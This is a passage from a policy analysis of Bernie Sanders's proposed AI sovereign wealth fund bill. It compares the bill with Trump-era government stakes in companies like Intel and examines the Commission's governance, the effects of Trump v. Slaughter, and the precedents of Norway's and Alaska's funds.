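The government owned no part of Anthropic, yet it could threaten the company's business with the military and defense contractors. The appeals court's reasoning could apply to other developers, since most can change their own models. If the California court was right about the motive, the government punished Anthropic for disagreeing with it, which is close to the loyalty test that Bloomberg fears.

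Companies can also gain favor without giving up shares. The Irish Times' *Intel chief executive learns the art of staying in Trump’s good books* (2025) notes that Apple's Tim Cook gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and gave him a gold-mounted plaque. Apple soon escaped new tariffs on chips. The newspaper calls Cook's approach calculated appeasement, but Apple's promises to invest in the United States could also explain why it escaped the tariffs.

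A public stake might have helped Anthropic. At the $900 billion valuation NOTUS reported, 5% of the company would have been worth $45 billion, and officials might have hesitated to damage an investment of that size. Their restraint would also have been favoritism, but it would have protected the company from what one court considered an abuse of power.

### Which links the evidence supports

| Link in Bloomberg's argument | Existing stakes | AI developers |
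|---|---|---|
| Officials care what the shares are worth | Well supported by Trump's conduct over Intel | Likely, even with a small stake |
| The government favors the company | Some support, mostly from help agreed in the same deal | Conjecture |
| Rivals turn to lobbying | Little direct evidence | Conjecture |
| Companies choose politically safe projects | One clear case, through a veto at U.S. Steel | Possible with a veto or enough votes |
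| Failure brings a bailout | Untested | Conjecture |

The third link is especially hard to test because companies were lobbying Washington long before it bought shares. A useful study would compare lobbying by competitors before and after the government bought into an industry. Most of the stakes are too recent for that, and the lack of an official list of them makes such a study harder.

Bloomberg expects a stake to give officials a reason to misuse their power, but the Intel papers also suggest that officials used their power over grants to get the stake in the first place. AI developers could face similar pressure because they depend on the government for contracts and export permission. After what happened to Intel and Anthropic, an AI company might offer shares just to avoid the risk of being punished for refusing.

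## The favoritism charge applied to Sanders

Sanders's bill avoids several of the faults in Trump's deals. Companies wouldn't negotiate their terms, every large AI company would owe the same share, and the public could look up how the government had voted. Bloomberg's column mentions the 50% stake but none of the bill's safeguards. The most important safeguard limits the president's power to fire the people in charge. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court issued a ruling under which that limit is probably unconstitutional.

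### The dangers and the rules against them

The Commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint its seven members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. Each member other than the chair and vice chair would fill a role dedicated to labor, fund management, AI, privacy, or public safety and national security.

The U.S. Senate text has a rule for most of the dangers that Bloomberg describes.

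| Danger | Rule in the bill |
|---|---|
| Private deals | The Commission publishes its shareholder votes every quarter |
| One-party control | At most four commissioners belong to the same party |
| Personal profit | Commissioners, their spouses and their dependents own nothing in the AI companies the bill covers |
| Revolving doors | Commissioners can't have worked for a covered company in the previous two years, or take a job or pay from one for five years afterward |
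| Pressure from the president | He can remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Collusion | The Commission can't use its votes to coordinate competitors |
| Rescues | The fund's money can't go to a failing company |

The ethics rules are strict by Washington's standards. Federal law mostly restricts former senior officials from lobbying their old colleagues for a year or two, and they can usually take an industry job right away. The president faces even fewer limits. Accounts in Trump's name bought Intel shares while his administration owned part of the company, but a commissioner would have to sell such shares on taking office.

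### Who chooses the commissioners

The president could appoint only people on seven lists, four drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three by the Speaker of the House. The minority party would control none of the lists, although Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes the candidates as "bipartisan names". The two leaders would have to consult senior committee members from both parties on five of the seats, but they could ignore the advice. They wouldn't have to consult anyone on the chair and vice chair.

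The bill also sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could submit one name and leave the president no choice. When Sanders introduced it, Republicans held the White House and both leadership posts, so Trump's party would have controlled every stage of the appointments. Democrats will take both posts in January, so the two parties would have to share the appointments while Trump is president.

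The limit of four members from one party helps less than it seems to, because leaders could fill the other three seats with independents who agree with them. A stronger rule would let the minority party's leaders draw up some of the lists.

The seven terms aren't staggered either. If the first commissioners started together, their terms would end together, and whoever held power that year could replace them all. Federal Reserve governors, by contrast, serve staggered 14-year terms.

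### People and decisions the rules leave out

The employment bars apply only to commissioners. The Commission's staff and the fund's representatives on company boards could come straight from an AI company and go back to one afterward. This is a serious gap because the staff might do much of the work. The bill pays commissioners by the day, which suggests that some would serve part-time.

The disclosure rules have a similar weakness. The quarterly record would cover votes that the fund cast as a shareholder, but company boards make most important business decisions. For board decisions, the bill requires an annual report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company. Another clause forbids commissioners from serving on those boards, so as written the report would cover nobody, which is probably a drafting mistake.

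Nor would the Commission have to record its meetings with executives or the White House, where a private deal would most likely take shape.

The Commission would also sit inside the Treasury and have to consult the labor secretary about managing the fund. Consultation wouldn't give the labor secretary a veto. But the treasury secretary, whom the president can fire at any time, would write the tax regulations, value shares that aren't publicly traded and adjust the computing threshold every year. That threshold could decide whether an AI developer had to give up half its shares. A company near the threshold would have good reason to lobby the Treasury, even though the tax rate was fixed.

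### Would the ban on bailouts hold?

The ban covers only the fund's own money. Congress could still rescue an AI company with ordinary tax revenue. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the plan would give the government reasons to make sure these companies never fail.

Lenders might expect a rescue whatever the bill promised. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, explains that lenders who think the government will step in spend less effort checking a company's risks. Its managers can then borrow more and gamble more, and taxpayers pay if the gambles fail.

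R Street's example is the government-sponsored enterprises, private companies that Congress created to support lending. Their debt carried a statement that the government did not guarantee it, yet the government repeatedly helped them. The best-known cases are the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the Treasury rescued in 2008. Its support grew to about $190 billion, and the companies later paid the Treasury more than that in dividends.

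The Fannie and Freddie example is strong evidence that a written promise may not hold in a crisis. It is weaker evidence against public ownership, because private investors owned both companies before the rescue. The bill's ban would still help, since the Commission couldn't quietly rescue a company and Congress would have to vote publicly on any bailout.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for the Commission

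A commissioner who can be fired for how she votes isn't independent, however carefully Congress chose her. Congress has long tried to prevent such firings with "for-cause" protection, which lets the president fire an official only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The law review essay *A President Unbound* says this protection is meant to keep agencies from becoming political tools that reward allies and punish enemies, which is very close to what worries Bloomberg.

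The Supreme Court had allowed such protection since its 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter 6–3 on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held that the president must be able to remove at will people who exercise his executive power, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The FTC law let a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Sanders's bill uses the same words.

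The ruling doesn't settle the matter for a body like the Commission, because the Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), lower courts will now decide agency by agency. The Commission's defenders could reasonably argue that it differs from the FTC, which writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The Commission would do none of these and would act as a shareholder, much as a public pension fund does.

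The opposing argument is stronger. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. The Commission would have a mandate to promote worker welfare and public safety inside private companies, even at their owners' expense. It would also be part of the Treasury, an executive department.

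The Commission probably couldn't rely on the exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave a Federal Reserve governor in her job while her lawsuit continued. The majority relied on a tradition of protecting monetary policy from politics that goes back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, and there is no such tradition for how shares in AI companies are voted.

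The old banks are an awkward precedent for Sanders. The government owned part of each, but neither had government-appointed directors who were protected from removal by the president. The First Bank's directors answered only to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted this because he thought suspicion of political meddling would ruin the bank's credit. At the Second Bank, the president appointed five of the 25 directors and could remove those five.

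If a court struck down the removal rule, it would probably leave the rest of the law in place, as the Supreme Court did with the FTC. The government would then keep half the votes in every large AI company, and the president could fire the people who cast them. He would still have to choose replacements from the congressional lists and win Senate approval, but he could leave seats empty. If he fired the three commissioners from outside his party, the four from his own would still be a majority of the seven seats.

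He might not need to fire anyone. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court observed that a governor who could lose her job on a pretext would surely think about that when she voted. The same would be true of a commissioner.

Congress could partly fix this. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission can act. Sanders's bill includes neither requirement. If every decision needed five of the seven votes, the president's party could not act alone, and firing the other members would only paralyze the Commission. Paralysis would be a serious drawback for a fund meant to stop harmful projects, but less dangerous than one-party control.

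### A layoff plan before an election

Suppose an AI company wants to close an office in Pennsylvania, a swing state, two months before a presidential election. The closure would eliminate 4,000 jobs and save $600 million a year. Five of the company's ten directors represent the fund. The White House wants the layoffs to wait until spring.

A six-month delay would cost the company $300 million. The fund's half of that is about 44 cents for each American. Few voters would notice the loss, but the delay would matter a great deal to 4,000 families in Pennsylvania. If the fund's five directors vote against the plan, the board is tied and the layoffs stop.

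The directors could defend that vote as promoting worker welfare, one of the Commission's five goals. If they had approved the layoffs, they could have cited financial solvency. Private shareholders couldn't sue over either decision, because the bill protects directors who pursue the goals. An honest vote would therefore look the same as a political one, and no judge would hear evidence about the directors' motives. The quarterly record wouldn't include the vote, because it was a board decision.

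The directors would have just as much freedom in deciding on new data centers. They could approve one in a county that wanted construction jobs and block another on environmental grounds in a county where residents blamed data centers for their electricity bills.

R Street describes the opposite pressure. A president who had promised everyone an annual check would want the companies to earn enough to pay for it, especially as an election approached, and might push them toward short-sighted decisions. In the Pennsylvania case, a president could want both the jobs and the profits, and the Commission would be unable to satisfy him on both.

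Delaying the layoffs wouldn't by itself be cronyism. The workers would benefit whether or not they knew anyone in Washington, and many people would think the government was right to protect them. It would become cronyism if the company's executives agreed to the delay in return for a federal contract or an export license. Bloomberg's term "backroom" refers to that kind of trade, and the bill's disclosure rules wouldn't reveal it.

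Trump's administration has used its veto at U.S. Steel to stop a closure in Illinois. It needed a separate deal to get that power over one company, whereas Sanders's bill would create similar power at every large AI company at once.

### How Norway and Alaska handle politics

Sanders's two favorite examples have rules that keep politicians further from the companies than his bill would. Norway's finance ministry sets the investment policy for the country's fund, with parliament's approval, and the central bank does the investing. The fund can't hold more than 10% of the votes in any listed company. It publishes how it will vote five days before a shareholders' meeting, so the public can object in time. Under Sanders's bill, people might not learn about a vote until months later.

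| | The Sanders bill | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the fund | Seven commissioners | The central bank | Six trustees |
| Stake in each company | 50%, or 60% after an underpayment | At most 10% of the votes | Usually small |
| Main aim | Five public goals | Financial return | Financial return |
| Who decides how to spend the money | Congress | Parliament | The state legislature |

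Norway's politicians do still intervene. The fund's ethical rules can force it to sell its shares in a company, and in November 2025 parliament suspended such exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the rules might require the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies. But the fund's stakes are small, so a political decision rarely changes how any company is run.

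Alaska is a better guide to American politics. Its governor appoints the trustees of the Alaska Permanent Fund. *Board of Trustees of the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation*, a 2024 list from the governor's office, shows four members of the public and the heads of two state departments. The public members' terms end in different years, which limits how quickly a governor can replace them, but one who stays in office long enough can still appoint nearly the whole board.

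In December 2021, the trustees of the Alaska Permanent Fund dismissed its chief executive, Angela Rodell, without explanation. Alaska Public Media's *Alaska legislators want answers after abrupt removal of Permanent Fund CEO* (2021) reported that all five trustees Governor Mike Dunleavy had appointed or reappointed voted to remove her. Rodell called it "political retribution", according to the Juneau Empire's *Former APFC CEO says firing was politically motivated*. Dunleavy denied any involvement.

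The legislature hired a law firm to find out whether the dismissal was political. In *Report of Investigation Regarding Termination of Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation Executive Director*, Trickey, Slottee and Scully (2022) concluded that the trustees had broken the fund's own policies for evaluating its chief, although firing her was probably legal, according to the SWF Institute's *Law Firm Releases Report on Former APFC Executive Director Rodell's Termination* (2022). This doesn't prove that Dunleavy ordered the firing. But the trustees' written rules didn't stop them from removing her without a proper evaluation, which is a warning for anyone relying on the text of Sanders's bill.

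Alaskans also fight over the annual payment. The fund's investments supply more than 60% of the state's general-purpose revenue, according to Alaska Public Media (2025), so a bigger check leaves less for schools and other services. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The largest came a few weeks before Dunleavy won reelection, though high oil prices had also given the state more money that year. In 2026, also an election year, the legislature set the dividend at $1,000 and added $200 for energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026).

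Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*, reported that former governor Bill Walker, who was running for his old job, wanted to end the dividend with a final payment of $10,000. Walker argued that this would help close the state's deficit. But Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, argues that cutting dividends to pay for government makes it harder for middle- and lower-income families to pay their bills.

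Congress would probably have the same argument, since Sanders wants one fund to pay for both checks and public services. But Alaska's fund has small holdings in many companies, so politicians who want more money have to take more out of the fund. Sanders's fund would hold half the votes in a single industry, so politicians could also press the fund's directors to make the companies pay higher dividends.

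Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, writes that such funds usually employ professional investors and give them concrete investment goals. He adds that a national AI fund would need consensus, discipline and strong governance, all of which he thinks are scarce in Washington.

### One powerful Commission or many private deals?

Critics' best argument is the scale of Sanders's fund. The Trump administration had put about $30 billion into its stakes, most of them small. Sanders's fund would start with shares worth $7 trillion, more than 200 times as much, and four commissioners could decide how to vote them all. Someone who wanted to corrupt the fund would only need to control one small commission, rather than arrange favors company by company as under Trump's system.

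The American Action Forum expects the effects to spread well beyond AI developers. Businesses hoping to sell to these companies might worry more about their relationship with the White House than about their products. Private directors might also give way on company decisions for fear of government retribution. The forum points out that federal law generally bars one person from being a director of two competing companies, because shared directors make it easier to collude. It sees a similar risk in directors who all answer to one Commission.

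Katherine Mangu-Ward argues in Reason that Trump and Sanders differ mostly in vocabulary. "The right calls it national security. The left calls it democracy," she writes, and in both cases Washington wants shares, seats and vetoes. She also warns that the government can't know which companies will matter. The share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022, although many people in the 2010s thought its dominance would last unless Washington acted. She thinks turning Facebook into a regulated utility might have made its dominance permanent.

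The Facebook example is a weaker objection to Sanders's bill than to a deal with a few chosen companies, because under the bill the government would also own half of any newcomer that passed the $200 million threshold. It would still own no part of startups below that threshold.

Supporters can reply that open rules are better than private bargains. Intel's directors heard that refusing the government's offer would have consequences, and nobody outside the administration knows why it chose some companies over others. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would publicly debate a single rate that every large AI company would owe, and an executive couldn't lower it by flattering the president or donating to his inauguration.

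Sanders would add that power over AI is already concentrated. According to the U.S. Senate summary, fewer than a dozen "Big Tech oligarchs" now dictate AI's future, and voters can't remove any of them. But those executives at least compete with one another, while the Commission would have votes at all their companies.

The case for open rules is convincing on how the government would get its shares but much weaker on how it would use them, because the bill leaves those decisions to commissioners who have broad goals and whom the president could probably fire. Congress could remove much of that danger by keeping the fixed rate and taking nonvoting shares. But Sanders would then give up board representation, which he told NPR matters more to him than the money.
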